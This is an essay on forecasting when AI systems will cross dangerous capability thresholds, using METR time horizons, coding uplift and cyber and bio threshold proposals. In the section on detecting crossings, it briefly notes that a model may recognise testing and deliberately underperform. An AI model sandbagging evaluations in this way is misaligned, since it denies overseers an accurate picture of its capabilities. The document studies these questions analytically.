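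The best-known criticism of AI 2027's forecast concerns the curve with r = 0.9. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal argued that the forecasters had too little evidence for this curve and that it fits the historical record poorly. Titotal also objected that such a curve soon reaches infinity almost regardless of where it starts. With the numbers above, a present level of one hour instead of eight would delay the 100,000-hour crossing by 10.8 months if the doubling time were constant, but by only 2.3 months on the accelerating curve. The accelerating forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and much less on the measurements.

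Lifland replied for the authors, accepted some of the specific errors and corrected the model, but still defended accelerating growth as plausible. Their main reason was that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. This is an argument about what long projects require, so METR's past data can neither confirm nor refute it.

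Extending the accelerating curve backwards gives a rough test of it. METR considers 0.5 to 3 seconds a possible range for GPT-2's horizon. Traced back from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, the accelerating curve reaches three seconds in 2016, about three years before GPT-2 came out. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have been three seconds around the start of 2022, about three years after GPT-2 came out. A milder acceleration could explain GPT-2's actual timing, and so could a single change of pace around 2024, but they lead to very different forecasts.

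### Evidence from work inside AI companies

The evidence so far comes from test tasks. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate both the present level and the pace. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, even after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He found that this horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied, so the gap between benchmarks and real work was widening.

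A low level and a slow pace affect a forecast differently. If real work were always 33 times harder than benchmarks suggest, the gap would shift only the level and would cancel out for any threshold stated in METR's hours. A widening gap cannot cancel out, because it means that the ability to do real work has a longer doubling time. Expert speed explains part of the 33-fold gap. Naam notes that METR expected experts to be up to ten times as fast as the people it timed. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three unexplained, or six months of progress.

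OpenAI's published percentages give some idea of that doubling time. Assume that the typical task in each group is at the middle of its range by ratio, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. METR's S-shaped curve, drawn through the two success rates for each month, then gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
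| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row supports Naam, and the 50% row is close to METR's trend. They differ because the curve became flatter. In March, doubling the length of a task cut the success rate from 23% to 13%, but in October the rate fell only from 46% to 35%. The agents improved most on longer tasks, but the flatter curve implies they still fail fairly often on short ones.

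The flattening may not be real. Each curve is fitted to two points, and the 80% horizons are far below the shortest tasks in those groups. METR found that it could predict unseen results better by using the same slope for every model than by fitting each model's slope separately. With the slope β fixed at 0.6, the doubling time is 4.0 months on the shorter tasks and 3.3 months on the longer ones, at every success rate. Under that assumption, agents in OpenAI's data start from a much lower level than on METR's tasks but improve about as fast.

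The two readings give very different forecasts for a danger that requires month-long work inside a company like OpenAI. If a 50% success rate is enough, the crossing comes about 31 months after October 2026, based on the 50% row. If the danger requires 80%, the 80% horizon has to double more than nine times, which would take over 14 years at 19 months per doubling but less than three years at 3.6 months. Seven months of data cannot support a 14-year projection, but they are a good reason not to assume that horizons at high reliability will grow as fast as the 50% horizon.

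The tasks may also have changed between March and October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The figures exaggerate progress if researchers learned which tasks suit the agents, but understate it if researchers came to trust the agents with harder work. In that case, the slow growth that Naam found may partly reflect harder tasks.

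## Which matters more, the uncertain threshold or the uncertain trend?

An error in the threshold shifts the forecast by a fixed number of doublings, while an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling that remains. The trend therefore matters more than the threshold when the dangerous level is far away, and less when it is close. A short calculation gives the distance at which the two matter equally.

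### Splitting the error

Let n be the gap in doublings and d the doubling time in months, so the wait is W = n × d. The forecaster has best estimates N and D, with errors a and b, so that n = N + a and d = D + b. Multiplying out gives

W = ND + Da + Nb + ab

ND is the central forecast. Da is the error from misjudging the gap, Nb is the error from misjudging the pace, and ab is a small extra error from misjudging both.

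Suppose that a and b average zero and are independent, so that learning one says nothing about the other. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the whole is then the sum of the variances of the parts:

var(W) = D² var(n) + N² var(d) + var(n) var(d)

The square root of the first part is the threshold term, D times the standard deviation of n. It does not contain N, so it is the same however large the gap is. The square root of the second part is the trend term, N times the standard deviation of d, which grows in proportion to the gap. The threshold term is larger whenever the gap has a greater relative uncertainty than the doubling time.

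The date at which a fitted line reaches a given value is a distance divided by a slope, both uncertain. Edgar Fieller's *Some Problems in Interval Estimation* (1954) gives an interval for such a ratio. The interval is usually lopsided, because underestimating the slope delays the predicted crossing by more than overestimating it by the same amount brings it forward. If the data cannot rule out a flat line, the interval has no latest date.

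Reliability engineers also face an uncertain threshold when they predict how long a part with a growing crack will last. In some of their models, the level of damage at which a part fails varies randomly from part to part. Engineers can break many parts and record how damaged each one was when it failed, but nobody has a comparable record of the capability levels at which AI becomes dangerous.

### Where the two terms are equal

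The tenfold 90% interval for the threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.01 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the threshold term is 3.6 months.

The trend term depends on how much the forecaster trusts a single stretch of METR's data. If METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is a 95% interval, it implies a relative uncertainty of 10.5%. A forecaster who is unsure which stretch to use might treat 89 and 196 days as the ends of a 90% interval, which implies 24%. The table applies both percentages to a doubling time of 3.6 months and shows where each gap would put the threshold if the present level is 40 hours.

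| Gap | Threshold | Median wait | Threshold term | Trend term at 10.5% | Trend term at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 320 hours | 10.8 months | 3.6 months | 1.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 7 doublings | 5,120 hours | 25.2 months | 3.6 months | 2.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 10 doublings | 41,000 hours | 36.0 months | 3.6 months | 3.8 months | 8.6 months |

At three doublings, the threshold term is larger in both cases, and the standard deviation of the date is 3.8 months in the 10.5% case and 4.6 months in the other. At ten doublings, the trend term is larger in both cases, though only slightly in the 10.5% case, and the standard deviations are 5.3 and 9.4 months respectively.

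The two terms are equal when N equals the standard deviation of the gap divided by the relative uncertainty of the doubling time. This gives 1.01/0.105 = 9.6 doublings for the narrow estimate of the trend and 1.01/0.24 = 4.2 doublings for the wide one.

The 40-hour level comes from the press report that Faisal cites. Naam reproduces a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's capability index to place the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 40 hours, 4.2 doublings give about 740 hours (four and a half work-months), and 9.6 doublings give about 31,000 hours (more than 15 work-years). If the dangerous level is below four and a half work-months, uncertainty about the threshold matters more on either estimate of the trend, while above 15 work-years uncertainty about the trend matters more. In between, the answer depends on which estimate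 of the trend the forecaster believes.

A work-month is 2.1 doublings above a present level of 40 hours, so the threshold is clearly the larger source of error. From a present level of 8 hours, a work-month was 4.4 doublings away, and under the wide estimate the threshold and the trend contributed almost equally. In any forecast where the trend starts as the larger source of error, the threshold overtakes it as the gap closes. With a starting gap of ten doublings and the 24% estimate, this happens after about 21 months.

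Uncertainty about the present level should be counted with uncertainty about the threshold, because it also adds a fixed number of doublings. Including METR's spread for Claude Mythos Preview raises the standard deviation of the gap to 1.22 doublings and moves the break-even distances to 11.6 and 5.1. ErnestScribbler found that METR introduces another error by timing only the people who succeeded. Accounting for failed human attempts raised AI horizons by 28% to 47%, which brings every crossing forward by 1.3 to 2 months.

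People who have tried to estimate a threshold have also been less certain than a tenfold interval implies. In 2025, Jurkovic and Lifland each gave a range for the horizon a superhuman coder would need. If those ranges describe bell curves, their standard deviations are about 3.1 and 5.4 doublings, respectively. Jurkovic's median is 5 doublings above 40 hours, and his threshold term is 11 months, against a trend term of 2 or 4 months. Lifland's median is 11.3 doublings above 40 hours, but his threshold term of 19 months is still about twice the wider trend term. If the trend is a straight line, the threshold therefore adds more uncertainty than the trend to both forecasts.

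The uncertain trend can matter more when the pace is very poorly known. OpenAI's published success rates on its own research tasks imply that the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 to 19 months or so, depending on how the curve is drawn. If those are the ends of a 90% interval, the relative uncertainty of the doubling time is about 50%. With a tenfold threshold range, uncertainty about the trend then outweighs uncertainty about the threshold once the crossing is more than two doublings away. A danger that depends on high reliability in real research work could therefore be quite near and still be hard to date, mainly because nobody knows the pace.

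### When the doublings speed up or slow down

All of this assumed a constant doubling time. If the doubling time changes, uncertainty about the threshold widens the forecast by however long the trend takes to pass through the threshold range, which may be very different from how long it would take at today's doubling time.

Suppose the threshold lies between 5 and 8.3 doublings away. Starting from 40 hours, that is a tenfold range, from 1,280 hours (about eight work-months) to 12,600 hours (just over six work-years). The first doubling takes 3.6 months in every row below.

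| Later doublings | Reaches the bottom | Reaches the top | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 10% quicker than the last | 14.7 months | 21.0 months | 6.2 months |
| All the same | 18.0 months | 29.9 months | 11.9 months |
| Each 10% slower than the last | 22.0 months | 43.4 months | 21.4 months |

On the accelerating curve, the sixth doubling takes 2.1 months and the ninth takes 1.6, so the trend crosses the range of possible thresholds in about half the usual time. On the slowing curve, those doublings take 5.8 and 7.7 months. Knowing the threshold to within a factor of ten can therefore leave the date uncertain by six months if the trend accelerates, or by 21 months if it slows.

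On the accelerating trend, uncertainty about the threshold widens the forecast less when the threshold is further away. A tenfold range centred on a work-month starts less than half a doubling above 40 hours, and the trend takes 10 months to cross it. A tenfold range centred on 100,000 hours takes less than 4 months. If the doubling time were constant, both ranges would take equally long to cross.

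Acceleration reduces the effect of an uncertain threshold, but it makes a forecast more precise only if the forecaster knows that the curve is accelerating and by how much. The trend reaches the middle of the threshold range, 6.65 doublings away, after 18 months on the accelerating curve, 24 on the straight line and 32 on the slowing one. A forecaster who doesn't know which curve is right has a 14-month range of dates even if the threshold is known exactly. That is slightly more than the 12 months that a tenfold range of thresholds produces on a straight line.

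There are reasons to think growth in time horizons could speed up or slow down. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a horizon of one work-month. A 40-hour horizon is already in that range. They also thought that limits on computing power would slow growth somewhat, though more work on algorithms could partly make up for this. They were less sure whether training models to carry out long sequences of actions would keep speeding up growth or had produced a one-time gain from doing the easy things first.

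*metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 but still says the current pace suggests a median of about three years to artificial general intelligence. If growth slowed after 12 months from one doubling every 3.6 months to one every 7.6, the whole range from 5 to 8.3 doublings would come after the slowdown. The tenfold uncertainty about the threshold would then spread the crossing date over 25 months. Someone preparing for the danger would have more time on average but a much less certain date.

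The scale itself can produce a similar bend. Nguyen and Fithian found one stretch of it where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If the threshold range lies in such a stretch, steadily improving systems might pass through all of it quickly, and not knowing the exact threshold would add little uncertainty to the crossing date.

### When both errors point the same way

The variance formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. If they are correlated, the variance also includes twice the correlation times the threshold term times the trend term. A positive correlation means the gap tends to be larger than expected when the doubling time is longer than expected. At seven doublings and 10.5% uncertainty about the pace, the standard deviation is 4.5 months if the errors are independent, 5.5 months if the correlation is 0.5, and 3.3 months if it is −0.5.

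Errors in the human task times can produce a positive correlation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for the longest tasks are too short, and the leading systems would be further along and have improved faster than METR estimated.

The opposite error delays the forecast through both the gap and the pace. In the earlier example, where the longest tasks were estimated at twice their true length, the true doubling time was 4.2 months instead of 3.6. The gap to a threshold set without using METR's times would also be one doubling larger than it looks. The original forecast for going from 40 hours to a work-year is 20.3 months. Correcting either the gap or the pace alone gives 23.9 months. Correcting both gives 28.1, so a single mistake about task lengths accounts for a delay of 7.8 months. A calculation that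 treated the gap and the pace as independent would underestimate the chance of such a long delay.

Some thresholds are defined by the pace of progress. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is two years of progress in one year. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the process behind this threshold, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each model does more of the work of building the next one, so the next one arrives sooner. Evidence that progress is speeding up therefore shortens the expected time per step and also shows that fewer steps remain, so a forecaster cannot sensibly estimate the pace and the gap to the threshold separately.

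Doubts about benchmarks work in the same direction. Naam argues that AI systems are far less capable at real research than at test tasks, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the threshold on METR's scale is higher than it looks, and useful ability is growing more slowly than METR's horizons. Anyone who accepts his argument should forecast a later date for both reasons.

The correlation could also be negative, because defenders can use the same AI systems as attackers, and faster progress could therefore raise the skill that a successful attack requires. The crossing date would then vary less than the independent formula implies. We can only guess how often defenders would keep up, whereas the task-time problem is a known weakness of the measurements, so a positive correlation seems the safer assumption for a forecast built on METR's data.

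### METR's sensitivity analysis

Forecasters have mostly studied the trend. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI models would reach a 50% horizon of one work-month, then applied 10,000 random changes for each source of error to test how much that date depended on their data. They resampled the tasks, the attempts and the AI models, varied how they weighted the tasks and fitted the curves, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on how much human times differ. They kept the threshold at 167 hours in every version.

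The central estimate was late 2029, and the 80% interval was about two years wide. The limited set of tasks and the variation between attempts caused most of that spread. When the researchers used only the 2024 and 2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. They trusted this version much less because it was based on only six models.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" concludes that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to constant factors in the horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 50% reliability. Its example starts from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, the horizon reaches one work-month after eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8 years, but halving the starting horizon adds only 0.6 years.

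The calculation is correct, but it compares a large surprise in the pace with an ordinary one in the threshold. With 24% uncertainty about the pace, a doubling time twice as long as expected is a surprise of almost three standard deviations. A factor of two in the threshold is only one standard deviation if the top of the threshold's 90% interval is ten times the bottom. One standard deviation in the pace shifts the forecast crossing date by 1.2 years, while one in the threshold shifts it by 0.6 years. With 10.5% uncertainty about the pace, the shift from the pace falls to 0.5 years. At eight doublings, the trend may still matter more than the threshold, but by a factor of two at most, rather than the factor of eight in the original example.

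Letting the threshold vary would have widened METR's interval considerably. At 218 days per doubling, a tenfold 90% interval around the work-month adds uncertainty to the crossing date with a standard deviation of just over 7 months. Combined with METR's spread, this widens the two-year interval to about two and a half years. A hundredfold interval widens it to 3.7 years. Kwa and colleagues justified their choice of a work-month by arguing that new employees start to be useful after about a month and that a system able to do month-long work could write large programs or found a company.

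METR also warned that the analysis left out future changes in the trend and the question of whether the results apply to real work, which together accounted for most of its uncertainty. Later progress has supported that warning, since it was faster than the long-run trend. If the 40-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time are right, the trend will reach a work-month in the middle of 2027, more than a year before the 80% interval begins. The threshold could not have caused the miss, because it stayed at one work-month. The small sample of recent models that METR trusted less gave the better forecast.

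An error in the trend builds up gradually, so it has less effect on a short forecast. When Cotra made her prediction in January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. A horizon of 40 hours in November would be 0.7 doublings above that median, or 2.7 months of progress at the current pace. That would be a large error for a forecast of less than a year, but it is smaller than the 3.6 months by which the crossing date would move if the threshold shifted by one standard deviation of a tenfold range.

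### What moved the AI Futures forecasts

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reported that his median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut the 80% time horizon he thought it required from three years to one, and his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

Assuming a constant doubling time, which the project's own model does not, gives a rough split between the effects of the threshold and the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon was perhaps 2.4 hours. Reaching three work-years from there would take 11.3 doublings, and reaching one work-year would take 9.7. The number of months attributed to the threshold and to the trend depends on which is changed first.

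| Change | Threshold changed first | Pace changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon cut from three years to one | 8.7 months | 6.3 months |
| Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 | 14.6 months | 16.9 months |

The two changes together bring the date forward by about 23 months, and the faster pace accounts for roughly two thirds of that. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total falls to about 13 months, and the lower threshold accounts for only 2 or 3 of them. The published median moved about 18 months earlier, between the two totals. The project had also switched to METR's new task suite and added recent models to its data, so neither calculation reproduces the revision exactly.

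Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his median then moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, about as far as Kokotajlo's. The update lists no change to the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed. When a forecaster expects a long wait, a faster trend alone can move the date by a year and a half.

Opus 4.6 influenced both of Kokotajlo's changes. He lowered the required horizon because the model had impressed him, and its measured horizon was part of the evidence for a faster trend. A disappointing model could have led him to raise the required horizon and expect a slower trend. Here, the forecaster's judgment causes the positive correlation described above.

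By August, Lifland and colleagues had looked for a scale with a better-known threshold and chosen coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

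The threshold is less of a problem on this scale. The project's full model put it at 32 instead of 20, which would add only three and a half months. But the present level is much harder to establish. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold uplift in April, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 4, the wait to reach 20 is 13 months. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, it is 44 months. The date depends on the gap between the present level and the threshold, so uncertainty about the present level widens the forecast just as uncertainty about the threshold does.

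More recent surveys have not settled the matter. Anthropic's staff later reported twelvefold gains, but according to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The August forecasts for the Automated Coder also had very uneven tails. They assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

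| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Uncertainty about a finite threshold cannot plausibly explain the latest dates, because the 40 years between Lifland's median and his 90th percentile would allow more than 130 doublings at 3.6 months each. Dates that late must come from the possibility that progress slows drastically or that no system on the current path ever reaches the milestone. The forecasters' early dates are much closer together. All three have a 10th percentile in the first half of 2027, even though their medians are more than two years apart.

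### The revision of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic then gave the forecasters new evidence about the pace of progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI had raised that pace to 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

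All the contributors now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo previously put the median at about the end of 2028. thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his median moved from around 2030 to 2027. The definition of the milestone has not changed, and METR's report was the biggest reason for the revision.

The forecasters used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates. One extended the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation. This gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's record of how much research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much faster they worked gave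 mid-2028.

They also ran their full model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only those that produced the 1.7-fold speed-up in November. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the runs that matched November alone. The forecast implied by a given speed-up therefore depends on how recently the speed-up began.

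The methods' forecasts for the same milestone differ by about 16 months. But in the runs that survived the filter, AI research taste was usually also assumed to be high already in September 2026, at about the level of a median human researcher. The evidence about pace therefore changed the estimated trend and also raised the estimated present level, which narrowed the gap to the milestone.

thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but not with its size, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, on the strength of what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported, and asked whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He also noted that small changes in the rate of acceleration can make dramatic differences to the date. Both criticisms fit a forecast that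 relies on an accelerating curve, where the height of the threshold matters less and the latest estimate of the pace matters a great deal.

The size of these revisions does not show how much each uncertainty contributes to the remaining error. Forecasters revise their estimates of the pace often because new models and company data give them fresh evidence every few months. Evidence about the threshold is much rarer, and in April it amounted to one forecaster's impression of one model. An estimate can stay the same for a year because it is well founded or because nobody has learned anything relevant. Jurkovic and Lifland gave ranges of several hundredfold or more for the required horizon, which suggests that the stability of threshold estimates comes more from a lack of evidence than from a sound basis.

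## What would narrow the forecast, and what would not?

Every new model adds a data point to the trend, so estimates of the pace of progress should improve without any special effort. If measurements stay equally frequent and equally scattered, the error in the fitted slope is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power of 1.5. Extending a three-year record to six years would cut the error by a factor of 2.8, if progress stays on the same trend.

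A better trend line does not show where the danger begins. The table gives the width of the 90% interval for the crossing date when the threshold's 90% interval spans a factor of ten and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. It starts from the wider estimate of uncertainty about the pace, 24%.

| Gap | Median wait | Pace uncertain by 24% | Pace uncertain by 12% | Pace known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
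| 10 doublings | 36.0 months | 31.0 months | 18.6 months | 12.0 months |
| 8 doublings | 28.8 months | 25.9 months | 16.6 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 doublings | 21.6 months | 21.0 months | 14.8 months | 12.0 months |
| 4 doublings | 14.4 months | 16.7 months | 13.3 months | 12.0 months |
| 2 doublings | 7.2 months | 13.5 months | 12.4 months | 12.0 months |

Halving the uncertainty about the pace narrows the interval by 12 months at ten doublings, but by only one month at two. Research on the threshold helps more at two doublings. Narrowing the threshold's tenfold range to about threefold, which is half as many doublings, shortens the interval by five months at two doublings and by two months at ten.

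Waiting also reduces the effect of an uncertain pace, but the forecast interval can't get narrower than 12 months while the threshold range stays tenfold. With two doublings to go, the interval still runs from about two weeks to 14 months.

New data can widen a forecast. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive. The project replied that on average it should, but that the uncertainty could spread over more years if the milestone came to look further away, partly because computing power and human labour grow more slowly further into the future.

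### Learning from a threshold not yet crossed

Once the trend enters the range of plausible thresholds, every month without a crossing is evidence that the threshold is higher. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 53 and 528 hours on a logarithmic scale, a range that the trend takes 12 months to cross. At the bottom of the range, the chance of a crossing in the next month is one in 12. If the horizon reaches 167 hours six months later and the danger has demonstrably not begun, only the upper half of the range remains, and the spread of the forecast has fallen from 12 months to 6. The chance of a crossing in the next month is then one in six, and it rises to one in three after nine months without a crossing.

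The expected crossing date also moves later, from month 6 at the start to month 9 after six uneventful months. In this example, a forecaster who postpones the date by half a month every month is responding correctly to the evidence, even though they may look unreliable.

All of this depends on someone noticing a crossing. Let s be the probability that evaluators would have detected a crossing by the halfway point if one had happened. If they have detected nothing by then, the chance that the trend has already passed the threshold is

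(1 − s) / (2 − s)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the capability level will be crossed in the next six months, and evaluators then report no crossing. The chance that it was crossed anyway is zero if evaluators detect every crossing, 17% if they detect four in five, and 33% if they detect half. If they cannot detect a crossing at all, the chance stays at 50%.

Evaluators can miss a crossing by looking at the wrong models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Sophisticated attacks with biological weapons are so rare that years without one are only weak evidence of how much AI would help an attacker.

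### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Researchers can also try to work out where the danger begins. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum thresholds for all the leading companies. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, add up the results, and adjust the total for how widely the company releases the model. They can then compare the total with an acceptable limit, such as the $1 billion in damage that California's frontier AI law uses in its definition of catastrophic risk.

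The cyber calculation starts from worldwide damage of $500 billion a year and implies that public access to Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. But on the same assumptions, a model that never completed a simulated intrusion would add about $50 billion, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. Both figures are so far above the $1 billion limit that the calculation can hardly show at which capability level the danger begins.

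The starting figure also has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. How much this tenfold range widens the forecast date depends on how steeply harm rises with capability, which nobody has measured. If harm grows in proportion to the time horizon, the threshold is uncertain by a factor of ten and the date by 12 months. If harm grows with the square of the horizon, the date is uncertain by 6 months, and if it grows with the square root, by 24 months.

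Anterola and colleagues base their lowest cyber threshold on a test, which a model passes by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed all ten attempts. In April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. These results place the crossing within a window of about two months, which is far more precise than any forecast based on a guessed time horizon.

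The result still depends on the test conditions. The rule requires the lower confidence limit on the completion rate to be above zero, and a single success is enough under the exact method used to calculate that limit. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of meeting the rule if evaluators run ten attempts and a 79% chance if they run 30. The success rate also keeps rising with the token budget, so a model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

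The link to real attacks is even weaker. Multiplying estimated success rates for each stage of a similar attack gives an overall chance of 8%, compared with Mythos Preview's 60% in the simulation. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this sevenfold difference. They also describe higher thresholds, up to unaided intrusion into well-defended targets, but do not give equally exact triggers for them. Forecasters now need those higher thresholds because leading models have already passed the lowest one.

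For AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the earlier pace adds one extra year of progress at that earlier pace, (5 − 1) × 3/12, as does Anthropic's doubling sustained for a year, (2 − 1) × 1. They apply the threshold to Mythos Preview, which came out 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 and scored 16 points more on Anthropic's index. That is 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier pace of 16.4, so the model did not cross the threshold.

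Anyone with the scores can check this rule, which makes it better than vague wording. But a company that settles at twice its old pace would meet Anthropic's condition within a year and never meet the fivefold one. METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to twofold and far below fivefold. The fivefold rule is a clear reading of the condition, but it would be met much later, and choosing it does not show which speed is dangerous.

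For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not set a level. They found no test that is still hard enough for current models, validated across companies, and broad enough to cover the whole process from planning to attack. They also lacked expert estimates of how much AI helps with the physical and hands-on stages that hold attackers back most, and there have been too few attacks to check such estimates against. They do specify how the threshold should work once those inputs exist. For example, it could be crossed when simulations gave at least a 10% chance that AI doubles an attacker's probability of success.

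### Testing how much AI helps people

Uplift trials measure help more directly, by comparing how well people do a task with and without AI. For its trials on biological protocols, Anthropic set the signal at a ratio of 2, meaning that participants with AI scored twice as high as those without it. The ratio was 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. A straight line through those results would have reached 2 within about two months, but Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful.

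The trials were small, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so even the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 may be chance. If each ratio had a standard error of 0.2, a trial would need about 14 times as many people to reliably tell the two apart. Larger trials on several generations of models could show how uplift rises with capability and where it passes a chosen level. They would reduce uncertainty about the threshold for the people, tasks and equipment tested, but someone would still have to decide whether a doubling is dangerous.

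### Moving to a scale closer to the danger

The AI Futures Project found a different way around the problem when it replaced the time horizon with coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate uplift minus one, which is the extra output that AI adds. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 raises total output by only 9% but doubles AI's contribution. If this contribution doubles every D months, the wait from a present uplift U₀ to a required uplift U₁ is

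m = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Estimates of the required uplift are close together, but estimates of the present uplift run from 1.04 to 4. At Kokotajlo's five months per doubling, that range spreads the date over 31 months. If those 31 months are a 90% interval, the standard deviation is 9.5 months, close to the 11 months that Jurkovic's range for the required time horizon contributed.

Most of the uncertainty has therefore moved from the threshold to the present level. This still helps, because a company can measure its present uplift by randomly choosing which tasks its engineers do with AI, while nobody can observe the horizon that a future system will need. But the measurement is hard to get right. METR thinks its own estimates were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part.

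The pace of uplift is also uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so AI's contribution doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project notes that the 1.25 is a median for a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. It uses a doubling time of 3.5 months instead, because Mythos Preview was above the usual trend. From an uplift of 2, the Automated Coder is 15 months away at that pace and 21 months away at Kokotajlo's slower one.

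Faster coding is also only part of faster research. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI leaves the rest of their work unchanged, then under a standard economic formula their output grows with the square root of coding uplift. A twentyfold gain in coding would then mean 4.5 times as much research. For a danger such as biological weapons, coding uplift may be no more direct a measure than METR's scale.

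The AI Futures Project also extrapolated company revenue, and its three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Averaging three equally good estimates reduces the standard deviation by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.7. All three methods feed into the same model and rely on the same people's guesses, so their agreement probably narrows the forecast only a little.

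### Reporting one forecast per threshold

Forecasters can at least show how much of their uncertainty comes from the threshold. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, with the pace uncertain by 24%. A forecaster considers three thresholds plausible and gives half the weight to the middle one.

| Threshold | Weight | Median wait | 90% interval | Chance of crossing within 12 months |
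|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 hours | 25% | 10.8 months | 6.5 to 15.1 months | 68% |
| 1,280 hours | 50% | 18.0 months | 10.9 to 25.1 months | 8% |
| 5,120 hours | 25% | 25.2 months | 15.3 to 35.1 months | 1% |
| Combined | 100% | 17.5 months | 8.3 to 30.4 months | 21% |

The combined median is almost the same as the median for the middle threshold alone, but the chance of a crossing within a year is more than twice as high. The median doesn't show this increase, which matters most to a developer that needs a year to prepare.

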